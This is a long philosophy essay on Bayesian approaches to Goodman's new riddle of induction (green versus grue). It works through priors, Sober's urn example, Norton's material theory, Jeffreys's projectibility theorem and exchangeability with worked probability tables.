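# Bayesian treatments of Goodman's new riddle of induction and the choice of priors

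## What does Bayes's theorem say about green and grue?

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the new riddle of induction, a problem about such reasoning, in 1946 and made it famous in a lecture published in 1955. Every emerald examined so far is green, and people treat this as good evidence that the next one will be green too. Those emeralds also share a property that Goodman called "grue", which the next emerald can have only if it is blue. The past observations fit both patterns, yet hardly anybody expects a blue emerald. The riddle is to explain what, if anything, makes green the better prediction.

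Much of the later discussion takes place within Bayesian confirmation theory, which Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls the predominant approach to confirmation in late twentieth-century philosophy of science. The theory represents how strongly a person believes something by a number between 0 and 1, requires these numbers to obey the laws of probability, and uses Bayes's theorem to calculate how they should change with new evidence. Under this theory, observations of green stones do not favour green over grue, however many stones are observed.

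### Grue and bleen

Goodman's (1955) terms grue and bleen, from *The New Riddle of Induction*, are defined relative to a fixed point, which can be a date or a place in a sequence of observations. A thing is grue if it is green and observed before that point, or blue and not observed before then. A thing is bleen if it is blue and observed before that point, or green and not observed before then.

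| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Observed before the fixed point | grue | bleen |
| Not observed before the fixed point | bleen | grue |

The all-green hypothesis is that all emeralds are green, and the all-grue hypothesis is that all emeralds are grue. Until the fixed time in the definition of grue, every green emerald observed is an instance of both hypotheses.

On Goodman's definition, an emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue. A stone that was dug up last year and found to be green is grue, and it can stay green for ever. A stone that stays buried past the fixed time is grue if it has always been blue. People often picture a grue emerald as one that turns from green to blue, which fits a variant of the definition in Sober (1994), *No Model, No Inference*. Sober drops the word "examined" and calls an object grue at a given time if it is green and the time is before now, or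 blue and the time is not before now. An emerald that stays grue in that sense does change colour. The calculation below is the same on either definition, since both versions of the all-grue hypothesis imply that the emeralds examined so far were green when examined.

An obvious complaint is that "grue" is an artificial word, defined using two colours and a date. Goodman replied that the definitions can be reversed. If "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words, a thing is green if it is grue and someone observes it before the fixed point, or if it is bleen and nobody does. Blue is defined likewise. This definition of "green" has the same form as the original definition of "grue", including the date. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, gives the smallest possible case, with two emeralds observed on either side of the fixed point. If both are green, a speaker of the grue language describes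 the first as grue and the second as bleen, and so reports a change where we report none. Norton, in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, traces the novelty of Goodman's argument to this symmetry, because if the symmetry is perfect, any evidence that favours the ordinary continuation must favour the grue one just as much.

### Goodman's target and his own proposal

Goodman aimed his riddle at the philosopher Carl Hempel, not at Bayesians. Hempel had tried to define confirmation by logical form alone, as logicians define valid deduction. On his definition, roughly, evidence confirms a generalization if the generalization holds for the particular things the evidence mentions. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" have the same form, and the same observed emeralds satisfy both. So, by this definition, the evidence equally confirms two incompatible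 predictions about later emeralds.

An "emerose" is an emerald examined before the fixed time or a rose examined later. All emeroses examined so far are grue, which by Hempel's definition confirms that all emeroses are grue. It therefore also confirms that roses examined later will be blue. With a suitable choice of predicate, the same green emeralds confirm any prediction.

Goodman argued that some generalizations gain credibility from their instances and others do not. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives some reason to expect that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a lecture room is a third son gives no reason to expect that the man beside him is one too. Goodman called generalizations of the first kind "lawlike" and looked for a way to identify them. One proposed test was that they use only purely qualitative predicates, which do not refer to particular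 times or places. He rejected this test because whether "green" or "grue" contains the reference to a time depends on which pair of words one starts from, and he concluded that lawlike hypotheses cannot be distinguished from others on "merely syntactical grounds".

Goodman instead proposed entrenchment, a predicate's record of past use. People have made a great many predictions and generalizations with "green" and almost none with "grue", and Goodman held that this history makes green the predicate to project. Sober finds it a mystery why people's use of a word should be evidence that a hypothesis is true. A defender can answer that Goodman aimed to describe inductive practice, and Goodman did think that describing it well was much the same as justifying it, since he held that rules and particular inferences justify one another by mutual adjustment. Sober also doubts the description, because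 it isn't obvious that people find a hypothesis less plausible merely because it uses unfamiliar words. His main objection is that a word's record of use consists entirely of past events, and no description of past events is enough to justify preferring green to grue. That objection seems hard to answer, at least for someone who wants to know what the evidence supports.

### The derivation

Write H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone takes the evidence into account. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence. The posterior, P(H | E), is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. Bayes's theorem connects them:

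P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Likelihood and posterior are easy to confuse. The hypothesis that a ring of jewellers has hidden every blue emerald has a likelihood of 1, because it guarantees that we see only green ones, but most people would give it a low posterior.

In the Bayesian sense, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, even if that probability stays low. Sober gives two examples. Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.0000001 to 0.01 confirms it, though the hypothesis is still very improbable. Evidence that lowers a hypothesis's probability from 0.95 to 0.94 disconfirms it, though the hypothesis is still very probable.

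Now let E be the report that the emeralds observed so far are all green. If all emeralds are green, E must be true. If all emeralds are grue, E must also be true, because the fixed point has not yet come and a grue emerald observed before it is a green one. Each hypothesis entails the evidence, so each has a likelihood of 1, and the likelihood drops out of the theorem:

P(all-green | E) = P(all-green) / P(E)

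P(all-grue | E) = P(all-grue) / P(E)

Provided neither prior is zero, dividing one line by the other removes P(E) as well:

P(all-green | E) / P(all-grue | E) = P(all-green) / P(all-grue)

The odds between the two hypotheses stay the same however many green emeralds are found before the fixed point, because both give probability 1 to each of those emeralds being green. A single emerald found after that point would distinguish the hypotheses, but a critic could then choose a later point and redefine grue.

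In this derivation, Sober assumes that the observer draws from a population of emeralds and notes their colours. Someone who picked objects at random from the whole world would need a longer argument, because neither generalization entails that the next object picked will be an emerald. He also assumes that E was not certain beforehand, so that P(E) is below 1. Dividing by P(E) then raises the probabilities of both generalizations, so green emeralds confirm the all-grue hypothesis. This departs from Goodman, who held that a generalization like all-grue gets no confirmation from its instances.

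### Four emeralds

Suppose four emeralds, each either green or blue, are about to be inspected, and the fixed point falls after the second. The all-grue hypothesis is then that the first two are green and the last two blue. Neth's *Random Emeralds* treats every possible number of green stones, from none to four, as equally probable, which gives all-green a prior of 1/5 and all-grue a prior of 1/30. If the first two emeralds turn out green, four of the sixteen possible sequences remain.

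| Colours in order | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, green, green, green (all-green) | 1/5 | 1 | 3/5 |
| Green, green, green, blue | 1/20 | 1 | 3/20 |
| Green, green, blue, green | 1/20 | 1 | 3/20 |
| Green, green, blue, blue (all-grue) | 1/30 | 1 | 1/10 |
| The twelve sequences with a blue stone among the first two | 2/3 in total | 0 | 0 |

The priors of the four surviving hypotheses add up to 1/3, so the probability of the evidence is 1/3. Dividing each prior by 1/3 triples it, so all-green goes from 1/5 to 3/5 and all-grue from 1/30 to 1/10. The odds of all-green against all-grue remain 6 to 1.

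The evidence rules out hypotheses that held two thirds of the original probability, including the hypothesis that all emeralds are blue, but it does not favor any of the remaining hypotheses over the others. Suppose somebody had started with the two priors reversed, 1/30 for all-green and 1/5 for all-grue, and had also given the evidence a probability of 1/3. The same two green stones would take that person to 1/10 for all-green and 3/5 for all-grue, without any error in reasoning. Neth writes in *Gruesome predictions* that a Bayesian's policy for making predictions from new evidence is "already written into her prior".

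Whether the two green stones confirm the hypotheses equally depends on how one measures support. They do if support is the ratio of posterior to prior, since both probabilities have tripled, but not if it is the difference between them, since all-green has gained 0.40 and all-grue about 0.07. Sober prefers the difference because of an example from the philosopher Ellery Eells, in which one hypothesis climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 and another from 0.0001 to 0.001. By the ratio measure, the second receives more support because it has grown tenfold and the first only ninefold, yet the first seems to have gained more plausibility.

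Perhaps so, but preferring the difference measure is no help against grue. For any hypothesis that entails the evidence, the gain is

P(H | E) − P(H) = P(H) × (1/P(E) − 1)

and the bracket is the same for both (in the example it is 2). All-green gains more exactly when its prior was larger to begin with. Anyone who pointed to its larger gain as a further reason to prefer it would be counting the prior twice.

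### What is left for the prior to do

If all-green is the more probable hypothesis after the evidence, it was also more probable before. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach drew this conclusion in the 1993 edition of their textbook on Bayesian reasoning, writing that theories such as Goodman's grue variants "must, for some reason, have lower prior probabilities" (quoted by Neth). This argument by elimination is sound as long as we keep the judgement that all-green is more probable after the evidence. It shows that the difference lies in the priors but leaves open why the priors differ.

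In 2008, Branden Fitelson described a common worry about relying on a low prior alone to reject grue. The prior can look like "simply some sort of 'a priori' prejudice" against grue, expressed in formulas. The example of the four emeralds partly supports him, because the calculation preserved a bias in favor of grue as easily as a bias against it.

Howson later came close to accepting the charge and denying that it was a scandal. *Hume's Problem* (Howson 2000) defends David Hume's argument that observation alone never justifies a conclusion about the unobserved. On Howson's reading of Hume, a sound inductive inference needs, besides the data, at least one assumption that gives more weight to some of the possibilities the data leave open than to others. One simple rule without such an assumption lets us infer, after enough observed As, that the next thing will be an A. Applied to both green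 and grue, it implies that the next emerald will be both green and blue. The rule becomes consistent only if it requires more instances for some properties than for others, and the form of the words cannot determine which properties those are, because green and grue are interdefinable.

In the Bayesian version, the priors do this weighting. Howson compares Bayesian reasoning to deduction, which carries truth from premises to conclusion but does not supply the premises. Similarly, the probability calculus transmits inductive assumptions but does not supply them. "You must put synthetic judgements in to get synthetic judgements out," he writes. A synthetic judgement is one that logic alone does not make true. In the emerald case, he argues, an unbroken run of green emeralds reinforces the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue as well as the hypothesis that all are green, unless we choose priors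 that prevent this. He holds that whatever begs the question in an inductive argument lies in the priors.

De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, objects that the comparison with deduction fails. Conditionalization is the rule that one's new probability for a hypothesis should be its old probability conditional on the evidence. The comparison requires a justification of this rule that doesn't depend on any justification of the priors, and she argues that none exists. If she is right, Howson's claim that the machinery is neutral is in doubt. The result about green and grue mostly survives, though, because it is a theorem of probability that the two conditional probabilities have the same ratio as the priors. Conditionalization is needed only when someone adopts those conditional probabilities as new beliefs.

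Strevens reaches much the same conclusion using ravens. His word "blite" covers black ravens that somebody sees before the year 3000 and white ravens that nobody sees until later. "All ravens are black" and "all ravens are blite" both give the black ravens observed so far probability 1, so a person predisposed against either generalization will stay so. He concludes that confirmation theory alone gives no reason to prefer ordinary vocabulary.

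He also shows how easily a scientist can adopt this preference without noticing. Suppose she considers only hypotheses of the form "the probability that a raven is black is x", for various values of x. Every hypothesis on her list assumes that this probability never changes. By leaving out the blite-like alternatives, she gives them a prior of zero, so she is certain that ravens are uniform before she sees one. After seeing many black ravens she will confidently expect more, but she assumed from the start that the future resembles the past and did not learn it from the evidence.

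Strevens thinks the theory is still useful. If we assign low priors to grue-like hypotheses, then by Bayesian reasoning we should expect the future to resemble the past, and he thinks this conditional result is considerably more than we had before.

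## What does Sober mean by "No model, no inference"?

A low prior for the all-grue hypothesis is not enough to make the next emerald likely to be green. In the four-emerald example, suppose someone who has seen two green stones assigns these probabilities to the colors of the other two: 0.30 that both are green, 0.10 that only the fourth is blue, 0.35 that only the third is blue, and 0.25 that both are blue, which is the all-grue hypothesis. This person finds all-green more probable than all-grue but still expects the next stone to be blue, with a probability of 0.60.

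Sober treats generalization and prediction as separate problems and finds that each needs a substantive assumption about the world in addition to the observations. Statisticians call the assumptions that connect data with hypotheses a "model", hence his slogan "No model, no inference".

### Four problems

Sober compares all-green with all-grue, and next-green with next-grue. Next-green is the prediction that the next emerald, observed after the fixed point, will be green, and next-grue is the prediction that it will be grue, and so blue. He poses four problems by asking two questions about each pair: whether the past observations raise the probability of the green hypothesis more than that of the grue one, and whether the green hypothesis ends up more probable.

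For the generalizations, the higher prior decides both questions, as the derivation from equal likelihoods showed.

This reasoning doesn't carry over to the predictions, because next-green does not entail that the earlier emeralds were green. With E again standing for the report of green emeralds, write p for P(E) and q for P(next-green). Sober uses the covariance of the prediction and the evidence:

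c = P(next-green and E) − P(next-green) × P(E)

If the two are independent, c is zero. If each makes the other more probable, c is positive. Dividing the probability of both together by p gives the posterior:

P(next-green | E) = q + c/p

So the evidence confirms next-green exactly when c is above 0. If the next emerald must be green or blue, whatever next-green gains next-grue loses, and the same condition decides which of them the evidence favours. For next-green to end up the more probable of the two, q + c/p has to exceed one half, which means

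c > p(1 − 2q)/2

Suppose p is 0.5, q is 0.2 and c is 0.05. The green emeralds then raise the probability of next-green from 0.2 to 0.3, but blue is still much more likely, at 0.7. Green would be the better bet only if c were above 0.15. With the same p, if q is 0.9 and c is −0.05, the green emeralds lower the probability of next-green from 0.9 to 0.8, but green remains the better bet.

| | The evidence favours green | Green ends up more probable |
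|---|---|---|
| All-green against all-grue | if all-green has the higher prior and E was not certain beforehand | if all-green has the higher prior |
| Next-green against next-grue, with only green and blue possible | if c > 0 | if c > p(1 − 2q)/2 |

The restriction to two colours matters because, if the next emerald could also be red, the same observations might raise the probability of green from 1/3 to 0.5 and of blue from 1/3 to 0.4, while lowering that of red from 1/3 to 0.1. They would then confirm both next-green and next-grue, although the two predictions are incompatible.

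### The urn

The value of c need not be positive, even though green emeralds confirm the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, and that hypothesis entails that the next one is green. Goodman held that evidence confirms a generalization only if it also confirms the prediction about the next case. Sober's counterexample is an urn of a thousand balls that we know was filled by drawing at random from a source that is half red and half green. We draw 250 balls from the urn, and all of them are green. This raises the probability that every ball in the urn is green, but according to Sober, the probability that the next ball is green is still 0.5.

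As printed, Sober's example contains a slip. He has each ball returned to the urn before the next draw, which makes the claim false. Consider an urn with only two balls, each coloured by the toss of a fair coin. If the first ball drawn is green and is put back, the next draw is equally likely to pick either ball. The ball already seen is certainly green, and the other is green with probability 1/2, so the probability of a second green is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. In the thousand-ball urn, a single green draw makes almost no difference, but 250 of them would raise the probability of another to about 0.60.

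The example works if drawn balls are not put back. The 750 balls left in the urn are then like 750 untossed coins, so the next one is green with probability 1/2 whatever came before. But the 250 green draws have raised the probability that all thousand are green from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁷⁵⁰. Sober's smaller example fits this reading. He considers two draws, with the four possible sequences equally probable. A green ball on the first draw raises the probability of two greens from 0.25 to 0.5 but leaves the probability of green on the second draw at 0.5. So despite the slip, Sober is right that evidence can confirm "all are green" without confirming "the next is green".

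The generalization gains support here only because we have checked part of it. Norton describes the general pattern in *The Material Theory of Induction*. If a hypothesis consists of two unrelated claims, A and B, then finding that A is true supports the whole only because A is part of it, and does not support B. Here A is the claim that the 250 balls we checked are green, and B is the claim that the other 750 are green.

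This gives Goodman a partial reply. In his copper example, an instance confirms a generalization by lending credibility to claims about other instances, and in that sense the green balls do not confirm that all the balls are green. Sober has refuted Goodman's claim in the Bayesian sense of "confirm", but it is less clear that he has refuted it in the sense Goodman had in mind.

The urn also bears on Goodman's view that only lawlike generalizations get support from their instances. If all the balls in this urn are green, that is a coincidence. Being in the urn doesn't make a thing green, so we can't infer that a tennis ball would be green if it were in the urn. Still, drawing green balls raises the probability that they all are. Sober adds that population biologists routinely test generalizations by sampling from populations that they know came together by chance. In his example, c is zero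 because we know how the urn was filled. If we didn't know, a long run of green would make us suspect a common cause and expect more green.

Rudolf Carnap met a version of the same problem when he tried to develop a logical theory of probability. According to Norton's *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Carnap at first gave equal probability to every complete description of which individuals have a property and which lack it. On that assignment, learning that two individuals have the property doesn't change the probability that a third has it. Neth gets the same result for emeralds: even after 99 have turned out green, the probability that the hundredth is green is still 1/2. Carnap wanted past cases to count, so he changed the assignment to favour descriptions in which the individuals are alike. Norton concludes that the probability calculus did not vindicate this kind of inference,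 which followed once Carnap built the correlation into the assignment.

### Where the assumptions come from

Sober suggests that c would be positive for emeralds if some process fixed their colour as a group. If all emeralds have the same microstructure, and microstructure determines colour, we have reason to expect, before examining any, that they are all the same colour. He also gives this as a reason for assigning the all-green hypothesis the higher prior.

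Dagher, in *A Phenomenological Approach to the Bayesian Grue Problem*, objects that the idea of a common cause does not distinguish green from grue, because whatever leads us to think that emeralds are collectively green would equally support thinking that they are collectively grue. This seems right about the general idea, since "Emeralds get their colour as a group" implies only that they share something, which could be grueness. Sober's more specific suggestion does better only if the link between structure and colour stays the same after the fixed point. A structure that produces green in stones observed before that point and blue in the others would be a common cause of grueness. Sober concedes this when he says that his convictions about structure involve assumptions about the future, which he thinks nobody can avoid.

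Sober thinks that without any such assumptions, we cannot say whether the green emeralds make a green one more probable, let alone how probable it is. He takes this to be Hume's point, and a stronger one than the observation that the past does not logically guarantee the future. He also finds support in an exchange about ravens. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, seeing a black raven can lower the probability that all ravens are black. For instance, suppose ravens are rare if they are all black and common if a few are white. Coming across a black raven at random then suggests that ravens are common, and hence that some are white. Hempel answered that he had meant to ask what the observation shows when we assume nothing about the world. Sober sides with Good and thinks we can say almost nothing about confirmation in that case.

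Sober has a similar answer for philosophers who complain that an assumption about the future begs the question. They want to know which beliefs, based only on past experience and *a priori* reasoning, make green more reasonable than grue. He calls this question ill-formed and compares it to asking which kinds of butter can cut a diamond.

A Bayesian might simply give all-green a higher prior, but Sober, who admits to "anti-Bayesian sympathies", sees a dilemma. If priors are objective, he does not see how anyone could know them *a priori*. He also doubts that hypotheses like these have objective probabilities at all unless some chance process could have made them true, as the filling of the urn produces its mixture of colours. No such process made Newton's law of gravitation true. If priors are subjective, they only describe how strongly somebody believes something, so one person's finding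 all-green more plausible gives nobody else a reason to agree.

Dagher accepts that the probabilities in question are degrees of belief but denies that they merely describe a person's psychology. Someone asked "Why believe all-green?" could answer that a correct norm requires more confidence in it, not just that they happen to have more. If we ought to have more confidence in one hypothesis than in another, there is a real difference in how reasonable it is to believe them.

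That is a fair reply to the dilemma as Sober states it, since he passes over the possibility that some subjective priors are better than others. But the reply needs an actual norm, and Dagher proposes that we should expect the experiences we have had of a kind of thing to continue. This norm favours all-green, because green emeralds would go on looking the same to us, whereas grue ones observed after the fixed point would look different. But it also requires us to expect the future to look like the past, which Sober would presumably count as one more assumption that past observations cannot establish. Dagher leaves aside how we could know that such a norm is correct.

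### Simplicity

Sober doesn't deny that all-green is simpler in some sense, but he rejects simplicity, as he does entrenchment, as a reason to prefer it. He thinks simplicity is never in itself a reason to think a hypothesis true. A simpler theory may well be more probable than its rival, but then some fact about the subject explains why, and once we have stated that fact we no longer need to mention simplicity. He notes that someone could instead conclude that probabilistic theories of evidence are mistaken because they leave no basic role for simplicity. In his view, only a close study of actual scientific disputes could settle that.

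Norton (2022), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, gives an example that supports Sober's case, in which the continuation of the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 depends on what the numbers represent. If they are the numbers on the right-hand pages of a book, the next is 9. If they are the first decimal places of 359/2645, the next is 2. In Galileo's work they are the relative distances that a falling body covers in successive equal intervals of time, and he continued them as the odd numbers. Although this looks like a choice of the simplest rule, it can be justified without any appeal to simplicity, because Galileo also knew that the ratios are the same whatever unit of time one uses. Only laws of fall in which the total distance grows as a power of the time have this feature, and the first two distances, 1 and 3, fix that power at 2.

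### Norton's background facts

Norton's material theory of induction takes the dependence on assumptions further. It holds that no universal rule makes inductive inferences good, and that each one gets its warrant from facts about its own subject. For example, Marie Curie had only a tenth of a gram of radium chloride, but from this single sample she announced what its crystals look like in general. Her sample was also in Paris, but she did not conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris. Haüy's Principle, a result of nineteenth-century mineralogy, entitled her to generalize about crystal form but not location. According to the principle, each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic crystal form. Her inference was still risky, because some substances form more than one type of crystal.

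Norton's argument for the theory starts from the difference between induction and deduction. An inductive conclusion rules out some possibilities that the premises leave open, so any pattern of inductive inference would mislead us in some conceivable circumstances. The inference is good only if we are not in such circumstances, and whether we are is a matter of fact. Norton then denies that any single fact can justify inductive inferences everywhere. John Stuart Mill proposed the uniformity of nature, but Norton finds that claims of this kind are either false or empty.

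Sober and Norton agree that observations alone do not favour green. Sober thinks they must be combined with an assumption, though the calculation can be done even if the assumption is false. Norton thinks an inference is warranted only if the background claim is true. He also thinks that using probabilities needs a factual warrant. Random drawing from a known source would provide one, as in Sober's urn example, but Norton denies that every inductive problem has such a warrant.

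In 2006 Norton applied the theory to emeralds. The relevant fact, he wrote, is that gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour, while properties like grue show no such constancy. This fact licenses the inference from some green emeralds to all, but not the corresponding inference for grue. Norton revised this account in the later paper, noting that emeralds are a variety of the mineral beryl and that gemologists reserve the name for beryl that impurities have coloured green. "All emeralds are green" is then true by definition, and green is probably not among the few properties that crystallographers could safely generalize. (Sober had also noticed the problem of definition, but set it aside.) The revision makes emeralds an awkward example, but it fits the theory, because an inference that depends on facts about minerals should be open to correction by mineralogists.

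Norton argues that we know the facts about gems through further inductions in gemology and chemistry, each with its own background facts. A follower of Goodman may try to describe those facts in grue-like terms as well, and go on until all of science has a grue-like version. Norton replies that if everything changed together, nothing would really have changed. He imagines, ignoring gravity, that all lengths and times double overnight and all masses halve. An emerald that reflected light at 550 terahertz would now reflect it at 275, but no measurement could reveal the difference, because every clock and prism would have changed to match. He concludes that we would have two descriptions of the same facts, and that no theory of induction should choose between them.

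This answer works against a sceptic who changes the description of everything. It does not help with a world that would actually differ from the one we expect, in which emeralds dug up after the fixed point are blue while clocks and prisms stay as they are. Our reasons for dismissing that world come from chemistry, and chemists used models of their own to infer their conclusions from past observations.

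## Can green and grue both be projected into the future?

Sober and Norton ask for substantive assumptions about emeralds, but a theorem by the British scientist Harold Jeffreys seems to require much less. If a generalization has a prior above zero and every observed case fits it, the probability that the next case fits approaches certainty. The theorem holds for both the all-green and all-grue hypotheses, which looks impossible, since the next emerald can't be both green and blue. The American philosopher John Earman examined the puzzle in his book *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) and in a textbook chapter with Wesley Salmon, *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*.

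### Jeffreys's proof

A projectible predicate, for Goodman, is one whose observed instances support expecting more of them. Earman and Salmon give this idea several exact versions. Take an endless sequence of emeralds and a predicate F, and write F₁ for "the first emerald is F", F₂ for "the second emerald is F", and so on. F is weakly projectible if the probability of one more F approaches 1 as the unbroken run of Fs grows:

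P(Fₙ₊₁ | F₁, …, Fₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

F is strongly projectible if the same holds for the next m emeralds taken together, however n and m grow:

P(Fₙ₊₁, …, Fₙ₊ₘ | F₁, …, Fₙ) → 1 as n, m → ∞

A rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774 shows the difference between weak and strong projectibility. If the first n emeralds are all green, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one is green and (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m are all green. So after 99 green emeralds, the next is almost certain to be green (100/101), but the probability that the next 100 are all green is only 1/2, and for the next 900 it is 1/10. Green is therefore weakly but not strongly projectible under this rule. The hypothesis that every emerald in an endless sequence is green has a prior probability of zero, which remains zero however many green emeralds are observed.

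Jeffreys's proof starts from a prior above zero. Let H be the hypothesis that all the emeralds are F. Since H entails every instance, Bayes's theorem gives

P(H | F₁, …, Fₙ₊₁) = P(H) / [P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₙ₊₁ | F₁, …, Fₙ)]

The product in brackets is the probability of the whole run, with one factor for each emerald. The left-hand side is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the product can never fall below P(H). The factors must therefore approach 1, because otherwise the product would keep shrinking and eventually fall below P(H). With a prior of 1/100, for instance, at most 43 factors can be 0.9 or lower, because the product of 44 such factors is less than 1/100.

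A prior above zero also guarantees strong projectibility. Strong projectibility requires such a prior if we assume that the probability of an endless run is the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts.

A sceptic could escape by giving H a prior of zero. As Earman and Salmon point out, this makes the sceptic certain that some emerald is not F, "which does not seem like a very skeptical attitude". Karl Popper thought that in an infinite universe every universal law has a probability of zero. One argument for this is that if the emeralds are independent, each with the same probability below 1 of being green, the probability that the first n are all green approaches zero as n grows. But anyone who, like Carnap, wants past cases to count as evidence about future ones will reject independence.

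### Why the two limits don't conflict

The proof does not depend on what F means. Earman and Salmon apply it to a predicate that is true of purple things up to the 2000th in a sequence and of non-purple things after that. The proof works equally well for grue with the fixed point set after the 2000th emerald.

Suppose someone gives all-green a prior of 0.01 and all-grue a prior of 0.04, and gives the other 0.95 to hypotheses on which at least one of the first 2000 emeralds is blue. After 2000 green emeralds, only all-green and all-grue survive, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, so this person expects the next emerald to be blue. That emerald will refute one of the two hypotheses and leave them certain of the other. Jeffreys's theorem holds in either case, because it allows a limited number of low probabilities along the way, and one of them can fall at the fixed point.

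The two limits do not contradict each other, because they depend on different sequences of evidence and nobody could observe both. The evidence for green is an endless run of green stones, while the evidence for grue is 2000 green stones followed by an endless run of blue ones.

Popper thought he had found a contradiction. He argued that after some large number of emeralds, the probability that the next one is green and the probability that it is grue would both have to be above one half, and that we could then choose a version of grue that switches even later. Earman and Salmon reply that each predicate has its own point after which its probability stays high, and that no single point works for all predicates. At the 2001st emerald, where a grue emerald would be blue, green and blue can't both be more probable than not, so at least one of our two predicates must reach its point later.

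The theorem does help against grue. All-grue hypotheses with different fixed points are incompatible with each other and with all-green, so their priors can't add up to more than 1. If all-green has a prior of 1/100, fewer than a hundred of them can have a higher prior. Someone who keeps finding green emeralds will therefore eventually refute every grue hypothesis they had considered more probable than all-green. But the last of those fixed points could be a billion emeralds away. The theorem gives no information about how fast the probabilities approach their limit, which is why Earman and Salmon consider the result weak.

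### Hume projectibility

In Jeffreys's theorem, the evidence keeps growing and the prediction moves forward with it. We usually want to know about one particular future case, given what has happened so far. Earman and Salmon define "Hume projectibility" for this purpose. The sequence now extends endlessly in both directions, and F is weakly Hume projectible if, for every n,

P(Fₙ | Fₙ₋₁, …, Fₙ₋ₖ) → 1 as k → ∞

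In Hume projectibility, n stays fixed while the evidence reaches further into the past. Their example is the sunrise. Ordinary projectibility requires that if you see the sun rise day after day, you eventually become nearly certain that it will rise the next day. Hume projectibility requires that you become nearly certain that it will rise tomorrow as you take account of yesterday's sunrise, the one before that, and so on.

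Green and grue cannot both be Hume projectible. The 2001st emerald is the first after the fixed point. Every earlier green emerald is also grue, so the evidence that this one is green is the same as the evidence that it is grue, and therefore blue. If both predicates were Hume projectible, the probabilities that it is green and that it is blue would both approach 1, which is impossible. A prior above zero therefore does not guarantee Hume projectibility, since we can give such a prior to both generalizations. The person with priors of 0.01 for green and 0.04 for grue would give green a probability of only about 0.2 at the fixed point, however far back the record of green stones went.

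This is much closer to Goodman's riddle, where the evidence is from the past and the fixed point is in the future. However, it shows only that green and grue can't both be projected successfully, not which one can.

In *Earman on the Projectibility of Grue* (1994), Marc Lange argues that Earman missed another important sense of projectibility, in which all-green and all-grue cannot both be projectible. This sense connects projectibility to lawlikeness, as Goodman intended. The definition of Hume projectibility doesn't make that connection, because it mentions only the probabilities of instances. Lange leaves open whether his point leads to a solution, which he thinks depends on an account of lawlikeness. Much of Goodman's problem therefore remains, since his difficulty was how to tell lawlike hypotheses from the rest.

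### Exchangeability

A prior is exchangeable if it gives the same probability to any two sequences that differ only in the order of their outcomes. With such a prior for green and blue, predicting the color of the 2001st emerald from the k emeralds before it is the same problem as predicting the color of emerald k + 1 from the first k. Under such a prior, a predicate that is weakly projectible is therefore also Hume projectible.

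Exchangeability is not sufficient for Hume projectibility, although Earman and Salmon say it is. Someone who treats the colours of emeralds as independent fair coin flips gives every sequence of n colours the same probability, 1/2ⁿ. Their prior is therefore exchangeable, but no run of green emeralds changes what they expect of the next one.

Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone with an exchangeable prior over an endless sequence reasons as if each emerald were a flip of the same coin, whose bias they may not know. As the run of green stones grows, the probability that the next one is green rises towards the highest bias that the prior has not ruled out. It approaches 1 only if the prior gives some probability to biases arbitrarily close to 1. Someone certain that the coin is fair has ruled out every bias except 1/2, so for them the probability stays at 1/2.

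In *Grades of Inductive Skepticism*, Skyrms (2014) uses priors that meet this condition. He calls them "nondogmatic", meaning that they give some probability to every interval of possible biases. By contrast, a dogmatist might be sure that a coin favours heads. If it actually lands heads a quarter of the time, he will never learn its true bias, though he is certain that he will. Neth notes that requiring a positive probability for every possible sequence would not be enough, because the coin-flip prior already satisfies that requirement.

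### Equal weight on what?

Even with only two emeralds, the prediction depends on the prior. In *Gruesome predictions*, Neth puts the fixed point between the two stones and compares three priors, each of which treats some set of possibilities equally. In the table, G stands for green and B for blue.

| Equal weight on | GG | GB | BG | BB | Second green, given first green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
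| each sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| each number of green stones | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| each number of grue stones | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The last column is the probability of GG divided by the combined probability of GG and GB. In the second row that is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3, so one green stone makes another more likely. The third row gives 1/3 each to GB, in which both stones are grue, and BG, in which both are bleen. GG and BB, which each contain one grue stone and one bleen stone, share the remaining third. One green stone now makes another less likely. A person with this prior still learns from experience, but in terms of grue, since after one grue stone the probability of a second is 2/3. The prior also makes the first stone equally likely to be green or blue.

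All three priors are exchangeable for green and blue, because GB and BG have the same probability in each row. Exchangeability excludes the grue-based prior only when there are more than two emeralds. With three emeralds and the fixed point after the first, giving equal weight to each possible number of grue emeralds makes the probability of GBB 1/4 and that of BBG 1/12, although both contain one green emerald and two blue ones.

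The four-emerald example also used a prior with equal weight on each possible number of green stones, so each of the five numbers gets 1/5. Only one sequence has four green stones, so all-green gets 1/5. Two green and two blue stones can come in six orders, including all-grue, and these are equally probable by exchangeability, so each gets 1/30. Equal weight on each possible number of grue stones instead gives all-grue 1/5 and all-green 1/30. After two green stones, someone using the first prior gives the third a probability of 3/4 of being green, and someone using the second gives it a probability of 3/4 of being blue.

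Even without equal weights, exchangeability limits the probability of all-grue in this example to 1/6, because each of the five other orders must have the same probability. The limit falls as the sequence gets longer. In an endless sequence it is zero, so a person with an exchangeable prior for colours rules out the all-grue hypothesis from the start.

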